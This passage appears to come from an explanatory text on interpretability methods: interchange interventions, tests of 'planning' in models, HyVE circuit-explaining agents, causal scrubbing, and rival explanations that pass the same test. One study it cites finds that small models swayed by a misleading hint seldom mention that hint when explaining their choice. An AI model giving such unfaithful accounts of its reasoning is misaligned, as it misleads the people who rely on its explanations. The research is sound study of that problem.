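An IIA can be high for an uninteresting reason. Suppose that a researcher swaps State in 100 pairs of prompts, and the network matches the chain model on 82 of them. In 30 pairs, both cities are in the same state, so the swap should change nothing, and the network matches on all 30. The chain model predicts a new answer on the other 70, and the network gives it on 52:

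$$\frac{82-30}{100-30}=\frac{52}{70}\approx 74\%$$

A node with no effect would also match on the 30 unchanging pairs. If there were 80 such pairs instead of 30, that node would have an IIA of 80%. This matters for the carry variable, because a swap between two random sums should leave the answer unchanged about half the time. Mueller and colleagues therefore drew half of their addition data from pairs in which the swap must change the answer.

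Pairs whose output should not change are still worth testing, because they can reveal a swap that copies too much information. Another task in the benchmark uses the country, continent and language of a city. If a researcher copies everything the model represents about the city, the continent will change as intended, but so will the language. Mueller and colleagues had half of the prompts ask about the attribute they had swapped and half about something else. Copying all the activations then produced the expected output on only 48% of pairs for the continent variable in Gemma 2 2B, averaged over layers, compared with 75% for a method that learns which directions to copy. Reporting the two kinds of pair separately is most informative.

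That better method, distributed alignment search, learns its directions by maximising the match with the causal model on training pairs. Its score is therefore informative only on pairs it wasn't trained on, and even then more than one causal model can pass if the search is flexible enough.

### Claims written so that they can fail

Some words in explanations, such as "plans", are too vague to translate into a causal model until someone decides what would count against them. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". A "rabbit" feature was active before the second line began, and changing that feature altered both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. They described this as planning.

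In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) turned the description into two conditions. The first, which they call forward planning, is that the model has an internal representation of a word that causes it to produce that word later on, not merely as the next token. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write a context in which the word fits.

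Their example of a failure is close to the Dallas prompt. Given "The capital of Texas", a model might already represent Austin before it writes "is". If removing that representation stops it from writing "Austin" later, the forward condition holds. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the backward condition almost certainly fails. Being able to read a future word from the activations is not enough to satisfy either condition. For example, a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable future outputs, but no one would say it plans them.

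Hanna and Ameisen then tested Qwen3 models on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an" because the next word is "accountant". Features for "accountant" were active before the article. Removing them made the correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely on prompts the model had got wrong. The "accountant" feature might have made "an" more likely directly, rather than through the features that choose the article, so they repeated the intervention while holding all the other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, so the article features seem to matter. On rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance but showed no backward planning, a difference that would be lost if both results were described with the word "plans".

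Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for where a model stores its rhyme. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models they tried, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break between the lines of a couplet. They then replaced the activations there with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma 3 27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63% of its completions. The other models kept relying on the last word of the first line. An explanation that put the rhyme at the line break would therefore correctly describe what the activations contain in all three models, but would correctly describe what the model uses only for Gemma 3 27B.

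The figure of 63% comes from five pairs of prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 78%, and the test covers the rhyme rather than the words leading up to it. But an independent result in *What's the plan?* (2026) is consistent with it. Steering the rhyme at the line break worked in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. Even within Gemma 3 27B, the alignment map has to change with depth, because the information moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced the move to five attention heads. Replacing the output of any one of them had no measurable effect, but replacing all five changed the rhyme in 46% of completions. A map that assigned the rhyme to a single head would have failed its test, even though that head was part of the mechanism.

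Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a more general standard. The test case is a multiple-choice question with a misleading hint, a sentence reporting that an expert chose a particular wrong answer. In three small models, the hint raised the rate of choosing that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models seldom mentioned it when they explained their choices afterwards. Eftekharizadeh asks whether the hint still influences the computation that produces the explanation. The paper lists three kinds of evidence that researchers might offer and pairs each with a control designed to expose a false positive.

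| Evidence | What else could produce it | Result that would undermine the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect | These components matter for writing any text | Other components of similar type, layer and general importance do as well |
| Activations copied from another run change the output | Any foreign activations would change it | Activations carrying a different value, or no value, change it as much |
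| A direction in the activations predicts the variable | The information is there but unused | A direction fitted to shuffled values has an equal effect |

A researcher should count only the difference between the real intervention $I_C$ and the control $I_0$, where $\Delta$ is the change in the output:

$$\text{specificity}=\Delta(I_C)-\Delta(I_0)$$

The choice of control mattered a great deal. In one model, a direction that predicted the hint very accurately ($R^2$ of 0.95) had a clear effect on the output, and a bigger one than a random direction with matching geometry. But when Eftekharizadeh shuffled the hint labels and fitted a new direction in the same way, that direction reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect.

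The Sacramento test is less exposed to this problem because it requires a specific answer. Randomly disturbing the network might well make "Austin" less likely, but it would hardly ever produce "Sacramento", and random features succeeded only 0.7% of the time. An explanation tested only by a drop in the probability of "Austin" would need a much more careful control.

A failed test supports only the verdict "not established", because the information might travel by a route that the researcher didn't try. This could allow excuses like Sofia's again, but Eftekharizadeh guards against them by choosing the location before looking at any intervention results and evaluating each method once on held-out questions. Eftekharizadeh also doesn't keep increasing the strength of the intervention until it has an effect. A fourth model passed one of the tests, but the real and control interventions had changed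 its activations by different amounts, so even that result is hard to interpret.

### Having a language model write the test

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyVE, a system in which a language model forms and tests hypotheses. HyVE receives a circuit whose components are already known, along with examples of the network's inputs and outputs, and studies one component at a time.

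The language model first writes a plan for observing the component, writes and runs code to carry it out, and summarises the findings. It then forms a hypothesis about what the component does and writes a validation plan, which must include the prediction, the intervention and the result expected if the hypothesis is right. It writes and runs code for this plan and gives a verdict of "support" or "refute", with instructions to choose "refute" if the result is ambiguous. After a refutation it forms another hypothesis, up to a limit of three. After working through all the components, it writes an explanation of how information flows between them and what task the circuit performs.

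One of the test networks computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x, so the input c, x, a gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 observed that the first MLP layer gave almost the same output for every letter except x, and hypothesized that this layer detects x. To test this, Claude replaced the layer's output for an x with its output for another letter, and then did the reverse. The network's answers changed almost exactly as if the letter itself had changed (0.97 and 0.99 of the full effect). In the terms used for Dallas, this gives a variable ("is this token x?"), a rule, a location and a successful interchange intervention.

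The loop can also correct a mistaken hypothesis. In a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers, a HyVE agent first proposed that an attention head mainly carried the third number. Removing the head did not hurt the model's performance, so the agent rejected the idea. It then proposed that the head was a backup, and confirmed this by removing it together with two other heads, which made the model much less accurate. Someone who had removed only the first head might have concluded that it did nothing.

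Khan and colleagues scored the stages separately, which shows where the process breaks down.

| Language model | Hypothesis follows from the observation (0–2) | Plan tests the hypothesis (0–2) | Share of code runs without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.94 | 1.24 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.94 | 1.41 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

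The three commercial models almost always formed hypotheses that their observations supported, but they had more trouble designing and running tests. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests but nearly half of its code crashed, while Claude's code nearly always ran but its tests were weaker. The ranking of the plans is tentative because the scores for hypotheses and plans come from only 17 components, and the two people who rated the plans often disagreed (a kappa of 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

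Many of the crashes came from programming mistakes, such as arrays of the wrong shape or positions that were off by one because of the marker at the start of the text. HyVE allows five attempts per stage. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability 0.52, at least one would succeed $1-0.48^5\approx 97\%$ of the time. But the attempts are not independent, because a model that has misunderstood a tool tends to keep misusing it. GPT-5.4 left more components unresolved than the other two commercial models. For unresolved components, HyVE keeps the latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation, so the final text can include a claim that never passed a test. Khan and colleagues think that better helper functions would prevent many of these failures. Code that runs but intervenes at the wrong position is harder to notice than a crash, and it counts as a success in the last column.

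A plan that tests only part of a hypothesis is harder to notice. One hypothesis about a network that detects spam words was that a layer finds spam patterns by combining information from earlier tokens. The plan was to change the layer's activations at spam words, remove one neuron, and see whether performance dropped. Performance would drop if the layer mattered at all, even if it didn't combine information from earlier tokens.

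In the x-counting network, the second component is an attention head that averages the x-detector's output equally over all the tokens so far. One plan for testing this head was to replace its output with the average value of that output and check whether the damage varied with the fraction of x's. That test could show that the network needs the head to compute the fraction, but not how the head computes it. One of the final descriptions falsely claimed that the head attends mainly to the x's. Forcing the head to attend equally to every token would have exposed the mistake, because the output would have stayed the same.

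Bayes' rule shows how little a weak test contributes. If $T$ is the explanation as written and $R$ is a rival, then after a passed test

$$\frac{P(T\mid\text{pass})}{P(R\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(T)}{P(R)}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid T)}{P(\text{pass}\mid R)}$$

The equal-attention and attention-to-the-x's explanations both predict that removing the head will spoil the fraction. The last ratio is therefore about 1, so the test doesn't change the odds between them. For Dallas, swapping in California should almost always produce "Sacramento" under the chain model and almost never under the memory model. If those probabilities were 0.9 and 0.05, one test that produced "Sacramento" would multiply the odds in favour of the chain model by 18.

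An agent can reach a correct final answer without testing it well. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without HyVE's fixed stages. It identified the overall task as often as HyVE did with the same underlying model, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 cases it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

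HyVE tests only the components. It writes its account of how information flows between them after the last experiment, and Khan and colleagues don't score that account. They score the description of the task, and under the instructions for writing it, the language model must follow the input–output examples if they conflict with the mechanism it has found. The task description can therefore be correct even when the account of the circuit is wrong.

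## Causal scrubbing as a test of the whole hypothesis

An interchange intervention on State tests only one variable, but a circuit explanation makes many claims about what each node carries and which connections matter. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a procedure that tests all these claims at once and returns a single number. In an earlier draft, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues note that ordinary ablations are good at showing which components matter, but not what information each one processes.

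Causal scrubbing uses a node's label to sort inputs into groups. If a node carries only the state that a city is in, Dallas and San Antonio are equivalent at that node, so replacing its activation on one with its activation on the other should not affect the behaviour being explained. Causal scrubbing makes replacements like this throughout the network, then checks whether the network still shows the behaviour.

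### The algorithm on a three-node circuit

Suppose we ask a network for either the capital or the largest city of the state containing Dallas, San Antonio, Oakland or Fresno. That makes eight prompts and four possible answers: Austin, Houston, Sacramento and Los Angeles.

The hypothesis describes a circuit with three nodes. State carries the state, Question carries which of the two things the prompt asks for, and Answer combines them. The network also has a direct connection from the prompt to Answer, which could supply memorised answers, but this connection is irrelevant under the hypothesis.

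The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards:

```
scrub(node, x):
    if node is an input: return its value on x
    r = a random prompt
    for each parent p of node:
        if p matters to node under the hypothesis:
            y = a random prompt that gives p's variable
                the same value as x does
            value[p] = scrub(p, y)
        else:
            value[p] = the activation of p on r
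    return the node's output, computed from value
```

Here is one possible run for the prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas:

1. At Answer, the direct connection is irrelevant under the hypothesis, so the program takes its value from a random prompt, say Oakland and "largest city".
2. State matters, so the program draws a prompt about any Texan city, say San Antonio and "largest city". To compute State, it keeps the name San Antonio but takes the question from another random prompt, Fresno and "capital", because the question shouldn't affect State.
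3. Question also matters, so the program draws a prompt that asks for a capital, say Oakland and "capital". It keeps the question and takes the city from Fresno and "largest city".
4. The network computes Answer from these three pieces.

The run used five prompts, none of which mentions Dallas. If the hypothesis is true, the network should still answer "Austin". A network that relied on memorised answers would instead follow the direct connection and answer "Los Angeles". The program repeats this many times, starting from random prompts, and averages the results.

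Replacing a node's activation with one from another prompt, rather than with zero or an average, keeps it within its usual range but removes its link to the current prompt. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix shows why this matters with a network that normally uses modules M1 and M2. Parts of the network were switched off at random during training, so it can fall back on M3 when M2 outputs zero. Setting M2 to zero triggers this fallback and lowers performance only slightly, which makes M2 look irrelevant. Giving M2 its activation from another input doesn't trigger the fallback, and performance drops.

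Running the algorithm also requires researchers to specify details they may not have considered, such as whether two irrelevant inputs to the same node should come from the same random prompt or from different ones. The pseudocode uses one prompt for each node. Drawing the two inputs from different prompts would test a more specific hypothesis, because it would also break any relationship between them.

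### The share of loss recovered

Redwood usually measured behaviour by the loss, which is low when the network gives the right answer a high probability. For a single answer, a common choice is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is that probability. The score compares the scrubbed network with the original and with a baseline:

$$R=\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

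For the baseline, $L_{\text{shuffled}}$, the researchers keep the network's outputs but shuffle the correct answers among the prompts. $R$ is 100% if scrubbing leaves the average loss unchanged and 0% if the scrubbed network does no better than this baseline.

In the city network, let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ again be the amounts that the chain and the memorised route add to the scores of their answers. Here $\alpha + \beta = 8$ and the other answers score 0, so the original loss is 0.001 and the shuffled loss is 6.001. The hypothesis includes only the chain.

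| $\alpha$ (chain) | $\beta$ (memory) | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered | Right answers after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.001 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.104 | 98% | 100% |
| 3 | 5 | 1.604 | 73% | 25% |
| 0 | 8 | 6.001 | 0% | 25% |

In the third row, where memory is the stronger route, the scrubbed network gets three quarters of its answers wrong, so a score of 73% doesn't mean "mostly right". Its loss is higher than the 1.386 it would get by giving all four answers the same probability. The score is high only because the baseline loss is very high. With shuffled answers, the network is confidently wrong most of the time, which gives a much higher loss than equal probabilities would.

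The appendix says that the shuffled loss is higher than the loss from a calibrated guess, but uses it as the baseline because the aim is to explain why the network makes the guesses it does. With equal probabilities as the baseline, the same hypothesis would score −16%. The appendix also says that $R$ is not very meaningful as a fraction and is mainly an aid for comparing losses.

$R$ exceeds 100% if scrubbing lowers the loss. Suppose that two parts of a network each add an error of +1 or −1 to a numerical output, and that the two errors always have the same sign. The total error is +2 or −2, so the mean squared error is 4. Under the hypothesis that the parts are unrelated, scrubbing takes their activations from different inputs, so the errors cancel half the time and the mean squared error falls to 2. With a shuffled loss of 10, $R$ is 8/6, or 133%. If the hypothesis also left out something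 useful, and this raised the mean squared error by 2, $R$ would be exactly 100%, the same as for a perfect explanation, despite the two mistakes.

Something similar can happen when a network uses a rule of thumb together with a circuit that suppresses the rule where it doesn't apply. On data where the rule always works, the suppressing circuit only hurts performance. Leaving it out of the hypothesis makes the rule look more effective than it is, which can hide other parts that the hypothesis is missing.

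According to the appendix, comparing the scrubbed network's outputs with the original outputs prompt by prompt would force researchers to explain noise. For example, they would have to explain the exact outputs of a network with random weights, even though it does nothing interesting. A reasonable objection is that "noise" on one set of prompts may be a mechanism that matters on another, so someone who wants to predict how the network will behave on new data can't safely ignore it.

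A reader of the appendix also pointed out that a hypothesis can recover all of the loss even when scrubbing changes the function. In the reader's example, a network computes $\sin x$, the correct answer in the test data is always 0, and scrubbing turns the output into $\cos x$. Both functions have a mean squared error of 1/2 over a full cycle, so the loss stays the same. One author replied that comparing outputs wouldn't catch every omission either. If the network computes $\sin x+\sin x-\sin x$, a hypothesis with only one $\sin x$ term gives the right output for every $x$ but misses two thirds of the mechanism. The author advised being suspicious of a circuit that does well on one measure and badly on all the others.

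### What happened to the induction heads

*Causal scrubbing: results on induction heads* (2022) applies the method to a popular explanation of how language models continue repeated text. If "Dursley" has already appeared in the text, and "D" and "urs" have just appeared again, the model tends to predict "ley". Researchers call the attention heads that produce this behavior "induction heads".

An attention head compares a query, computed at the current token, with a key computed at each earlier token, and copies a value from the tokens that match. In the standard explanation, a head in the first layer records at each token the token before it. At the second "urs", an induction head in the next layer attends to "ley", because it followed the first "urs", and copies it.

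Redwood's team studied a small model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. They identified two induction heads and one previous-token head by what the heads attended to. They selected positions in ordinary web text where the last token was one after which induction tends to help. Replacing the induction heads' outputs with those from another text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. Scores in this study are fractions of that 0.053 gap, so the baseline is a model with scrubbed induction heads rather than one with shuffled answers.

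The first hypothesis was that the query and the value depend only on the token itself, before any layer has processed it, and that the key depends only on the previous-token head. The value part scored 90%, the key part 79% and the query part 51%. The whole hypothesis scored 35%.

The team then looked for what it had left out:

- Many heads in the first layer attend partly to the current token, which changes its representation in a predictable way. The second hypothesis included this average effect.
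- The model might match several tokens rather than one, so that a repeated "D", "urs" counts for more than a repeated "urs" alone. The third hypothesis let the query and key depend on the last three tokens.
- Three heads in the first layer attend to earlier copies of the current token. The fourth hypothesis left these heads and the previous-token head intact, which raised the score to 91% but made the explanation less specific.
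- The fifth hypothesis treated those three heads as if they attended only to the current token, and returned to the stricter account of the key.
- The previous-token head behaves unusually around quotation marks, full stops and a few short words. The sixth hypothesis allowed for this.

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard explanation | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 36% |
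| Average effect of the first layer | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 63% |
| Last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 77% |
| Four heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 92% |
| Three heads simplified | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
| Exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% | 88% |

The last column is not in the study. In every row, multiplying the three separate scores gives almost exactly the joint score. The scores are shares of a loss, not probabilities, so this match is not guaranteed, but it shows how three parts that look tolerable can combine into an explanation that fails. Redwood also saw a drop in a bracket-checking network, where two hypotheses scored 88% and 84% separately but 72% when combined.

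The standard explanation identified the right heads but left out some of their sources of information, especially for the query. When Redwood's team described the experiment to some of the researchers behind the original account and asked them to guess the score, their guesses were in roughly the right range. They evidently knew that the standard explanation was incomplete, but someone who had only read it would not have known.

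Here too, the score depends heavily on the baseline. A score of 35% corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. If the shuffled loss were 10 (an invented figure), the same hypothesis would have scored 99.7%.

These experiments also provide little evidence about labels. In most of them, the hypothesis was the network with some connections removed, and the remaining nodes had no description beyond "whatever this node computes". The sixth hypothesis comes closer to a label. It classifies each position in a text as typical or atypical for the previous-token head, and allows the head's attention pattern at that position to be taken from any text where the position has the same type. The team concedes that this is partly wrong, because it groups different kinds of unusual behaviour together.

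### Scrubbing and interchange interventions

An interchange intervention usually tests whether the model gives a predicted new answer, as when California goes into State. Scrubbing allows only replacements that leave the variables in the hypothesis at the values they need, so the prediction is always that the behaviour will stay the same. An interchange intervention also keeps the base prompt's activations everywhere that isn't downstream of the swap, whereas in scrubbing almost any of those activations may come from other prompts.

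*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes scrubbing as a kind of ablation that performs fewer interventions than other methods because of this restriction. The restriction does limit which interventions scrubbing allows, but a single run can still contain many of them. For example, one run on the bracket-checking network combined up to 51 inputs.

Scrubbing penalises a hypothesis for leaving out something the network uses, but not for including something it doesn't use, so it can pass a hypothesis that an interchange intervention would reject. Suppose that the city network uses only memorised answers, and that the hypothesis includes both the direct connection and a route through State that decides the answer. Scrubbing preserves everything the direct connection needs, and replacing State with its activation on another Texan prompt doesn't change the output because the network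 ignores State. The hypothesis therefore recovers 100%. But if a researcher puts California into State, the network still answers "Austin", which contradicts the hypothesis.

The reverse can happen if a researcher swaps one thing at a time. Suppose a network stores the state in three places and uses the majority value, while the hypothesis treats all three as irrelevant. Swapping any one of them changes nothing, as the hypothesis predicts, but scrubbing replaces all three together and the answer changes. This worry is realistic, since Ma and Rui's five attention heads had an effect together but not individually. The full definition of causal abstraction includes joint swaps, so it would also catch this mistake, but only if the researcher tries the right combinations. Scrubbing makes these joint replacements automatically.

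### How a bad hypothesis can pass

The easiest way to get a high score is to make a vague hypothesis. If a researcher treats the whole network as one node and labels it with its own output, scrubbing can only swap prompts that produce the same output, and the score is 100%. In the city example, the label "state" leaves four of the eight prompts to choose from, whereas a label that specified the exact prompt would leave only one.

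Redwood's researchers say they prefer more specific explanations, other things being equal, but their method doesn't measure specificity. They suggest a budget for how much a hypothesis may restrict the random choices, but don't work out the details. In the meantime, researchers can report what each hypothesis allows alongside its score. The induction study did roughly this when the team accepted a lower score, 86% instead of 91%, for a more specific account.

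Causal scrubbing can also fail to test a hypothesis when the dataset has too few replacement inputs. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with a particular first name at three exact positions and a particular surname at three others. Probably no other text on the web matches it, so the only permitted replacement is the text itself. Continuous variables cause the same problem because the algorithm requires an exact match. The team tried allowing approximate matches, but hadn't settled how to combine two hypotheses under that rule. If two features nearly always occur together in the data, labeling a node with the wrong one barely changes the scrubbing result.

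An average can hide a group of prompts on which the explanation fails completely. Using the losses from the city example, suppose that scrubbing has no effect on 95 prompts out of 100 and raises the loss on the other five from 0.001 to 8.001. The average loss is then 0.401, and the hypothesis recovers 93%. If those five are all the prompts about Alaska, "93% right" is a poor summary because the explanation fails on every one of them. To catch such failures, researchers can report the losses for individual prompts or sensible groups of them and look at the worst.

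Random replacements can also give a hypothesis too high a score. The appendix gives the example of a game in which a network must guess the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that the network can't compute. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Saying "I don't know" scores 0. The best strategy is to guess in easy rounds and say "I don't know" in hard ones, which earns an average of 0.25 points per round.

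A false hypothesis is that the network's output represents its guess in easy rounds and the correct answer in hard rounds. For a hard round whose answer is 1, scrubbing draws on other rounds where the hypothesis also gives 1. About half of these are easy rounds in which the network guessed 1, so the scrubbed network now gives the right answer to the hard round half the time. Its average rises to about 2.6 points because the hypothesis brings in correct answers that the network did not have.

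As a defence, Redwood proposes letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis. Each replacement must then be allowed by both the original hypothesis and the addition. If the adversary adds the distinction between easy and hard rounds, hard rounds can only swap with hard rounds, the network outputs "I don't know" again, and the average returns to 0.25. Such a large change shows that the original hypothesis left out something important. This amounts to searching for the permitted replacements that count most strongly against the hypothesis, instead of relying on chance to find them.

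The defence is incomplete. Redwood's researchers didn't know how to combine two hypotheses that divide the network up in incompatible ways, and they suspect that no efficient check can reject every false explanation. The defence can also be too strict. No short explanation of a real network is exact, so an adversary can nearly always find a replacement that does damage. Reporting the average together with, say, the worst 5% of runs would be more informative than reporting either figure alone.

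### Use in 2025 and 2026

Recent surveys still treat causal scrubbing as a standard method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) names it and interchange interventions as two popular ways to validate a circuit, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), on statistical guarantees for causal tests, cites it. But this doesn't show that researchers use it regularly. Khan and colleagues suggested activation patching, mean ablation and interchange interventions in the instructions for their circuit-explaining agents, and did not mention scrubbing.

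Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators, later wrote that there hadn't been much follow-up. He suspected that people avoided it because it is moderately annoying to implement and makes their explanations look bad, which he thinks they are. A reply to his comment lists some uses, including checks on explanations of modular arithmetic and on solutions to two interpretability challenges, but these involve very small models. The circuit-finding tool ACDC also took inspiration from causal scrubbing, one of its authors says.

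The amount of computation is another obstacle, because the algorithm visits a node once for every path from that node to the output. If each node has three relevant parents and the hypothesis is ten steps deep, a single run needs $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, visits at the deepest level. An attribution graph with hundreds of nodes could need far more, unless the algorithm explores only a sample of the paths.

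The scores have proved difficult to use. A few months after publication, one of the authors wrote that their biggest regret about the research was overestimating how well they understood these numbers. They would have been sympathetic to calling an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%, but they couldn't say whether a much lower score meant "mostly right with minor omissions" or "useless". They proposed using the score to search for explanations, then judging those explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the network. Redwood stopped working on interpretability within months, and Shlegeris says the poor scores helped convince the team to stop.

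## When different explanations pass the same test

An explanation with a perfect score can still be false, because a rival explanation might get the same score. The argument has three steps:

1. A test tries only some of the possible interventions.
2. Explanations that disagree about a network's steps can predict the same results for all of those interventions.
3. A pass therefore supports every explanation that predicted those results, and gives no reason to choose one of them over the others.

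Critics of causal scrubbing pointed to pairs of explanations that describe different ways of computing the same function. In an invented example, a network reads two whole numbers and outputs whether their sum is even. According to one explanation, the network adds the numbers and checks the total. According to another, it only checks whether both are even or both are odd, without adding them. If a researcher treats the network as a single node, both explanations give that node the same function, so scrubbing permits the same replacements and returns the same score. Redwood's researchers acknowledged this limit when they published the method.

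Giving each step its own node often solves this problem. In the earlier network that adds three numbers, one hypothesis is that a certain place stores $x+y$, and a rival hypothesis is that it stores $y+z$. For the earlier swap from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3), both predict 12 (9 + 3 and 1 + 11), so that pair of inputs can't separate them. With (4, 5, 7) as the source, they predict 12 and 13, so the first test failed to separate them only because of the choice of inputs.

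For the even-or-odd network, no pair of runs can show that the adding explanation is false. Suppose the network never adds, and one node stores only whether the first number is odd. Under the adding explanation, this node stores the number itself. If a researcher copies the node's activation from a run where the first number is 8 into a run on 3 and 5, the adding explanation predicts a total of 13, so the output should be "odd". The network does output "odd", because it now has one even and one odd number. The same thing happens for every pair, so the false explanation gets an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. It also passes causal scrubbing, even with a node for each step.

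Two explanations can agree on every intervention of a given kind, in which case running more of those interventions won't distinguish them. It is still uncertain whether this happens often in trained networks or only in contrived examples.

### Counting the explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

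In the first of two searches, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and kept those whose outputs were all correct. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 readings each, 45,543 in total. In the second search, they started from two known algorithms for building XOR out of simpler gates and looked for neurons that could stand for those gates. This gave 159 alignment maps with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

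The 45,543 readings only had to fit the activations and were not required to pass an intervention test. Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, so there are far fewer than 45,543 different accounts of how the network computes XOR. The 159 maps are stronger evidence because they passed a causal test, and the researchers had tried only two of the 56 XOR formulas they could list for a network of that depth.

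When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect map of the smallest kind, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so different gates can easily agree on all of them. A richer behaviour should rule out more explanations, and one result supports this. When the researchers trained a network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, but did not fall significantly after that. The problem also remained in a more realistic task. A larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

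Nobody can make such a count for a language model, so it is unclear how many other explanations would pass the same test as a typical circuit explanation. Preferring the simplest explanation would help, but in these experiments it still left more than one.

### How much freedom should the alignment map have?

The number of rivals also depends on how a researcher may match variables to activations. In distributed alignment search, a reversible function $\phi$ first re-describes the activations at a layer as a new set of coordinates. The researcher swaps some of those coordinates and then applies the inverse function:

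$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_b)\ \text{with the coordinates for } X \text{ taken from } \phi(h_c)\big)$$

Here $h_b$ and $h_c$ are the activations on the base and source inputs. Researchers normally restrict $\phi$ to rotations or similar linear functions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed it to be any reversible function, and proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

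- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as all finite texts do.
- Different inputs always give different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, $\phi$ can act as a very large look-up table. Since every input has its own activations and every output is reachable, the table can pair each swapped combination with activations that produce the answer the algorithm requires. The theorem covers every swap between possible inputs, so testing more pairs would not help.

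Sutter and colleagues then trained such functions on real networks. In one task, the model read an opening that introduced Juana and Kristi, then had to complete a sentence like "Kristi gave it to". The algorithm had a variable for the order of the names. With a flexible $\phi$, it matched untrained Pythia language models with up to 100% accuracy on held-out examples. These models had random weights and no procedure for the task, so the match must have come from $\phi$.

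On another task, a small network checked whether the first two inputs were the same, whether the last two were, and whether those two results agreed. Linear functions matched the algorithm well in the early layers and much worse in the third, which would suggest that the network holds the comparisons early on. A flexible function matched it nearly perfectly in every layer, which removed the support for that conclusion.

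Explanations can again fail the test if the alignment map is restricted. With linear maps, accuracy on the name task roughly followed the largest Pythia model's own accuracy during training, as it should in a useful test, although it was sometimes higher. Sutter and colleagues suggest linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the features linearly, but they have no principled rule for other cases. They also found that the flexible map failed when the test prompts used names absent from its training data. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that a perfect map exists but not that a map learned from some examples will work on others.

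Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect this to an old problem in philosophy. If a physical system runs a program whenever its states can be mapped onto the program's states, then far too many systems count as running too many programs. They argue that generalisation and prediction are the best guides to which mappings to allow.

One of their examples, which uses the same task of comparing two pairs of inputs, shows how a reversible renaming can turn a network that lacks an intermediate step into one that has it. Suppose a network computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. It also compares the first two, but never uses the result. Define a new variable that is 1 when this unused result equals the final answer. In every ordinary run, the new variable is 1 exactly when the last two inputs match, although the network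 never compared them separately. In the new variables, the network appears to compare each pair and then combine the results. But changing only the first comparison in the new variables means changing both that comparison and the final answer in the original ones. If each original value lies along its own direction, a linear map can't define the new variable, because whether two values are equal is not a weighted sum of them.

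Linear maps can still produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding to a language model a neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. The model behaves exactly as before. Suppose someone claims that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

Suppose the new neuron is −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman", and the value along the direction that controls the verb is −1 for "is" and 1 for "are". The two subjects then have activations (−2, −1) and (2, −1). If a researcher replaces only the component of "the man" along the diagonal between these directions with that of "the woman", both numbers for "the man" rise by 2, giving (0, 1). The model then continues with "are", as the false explanation predicts, even though the gender neuron affects nothing in the model.

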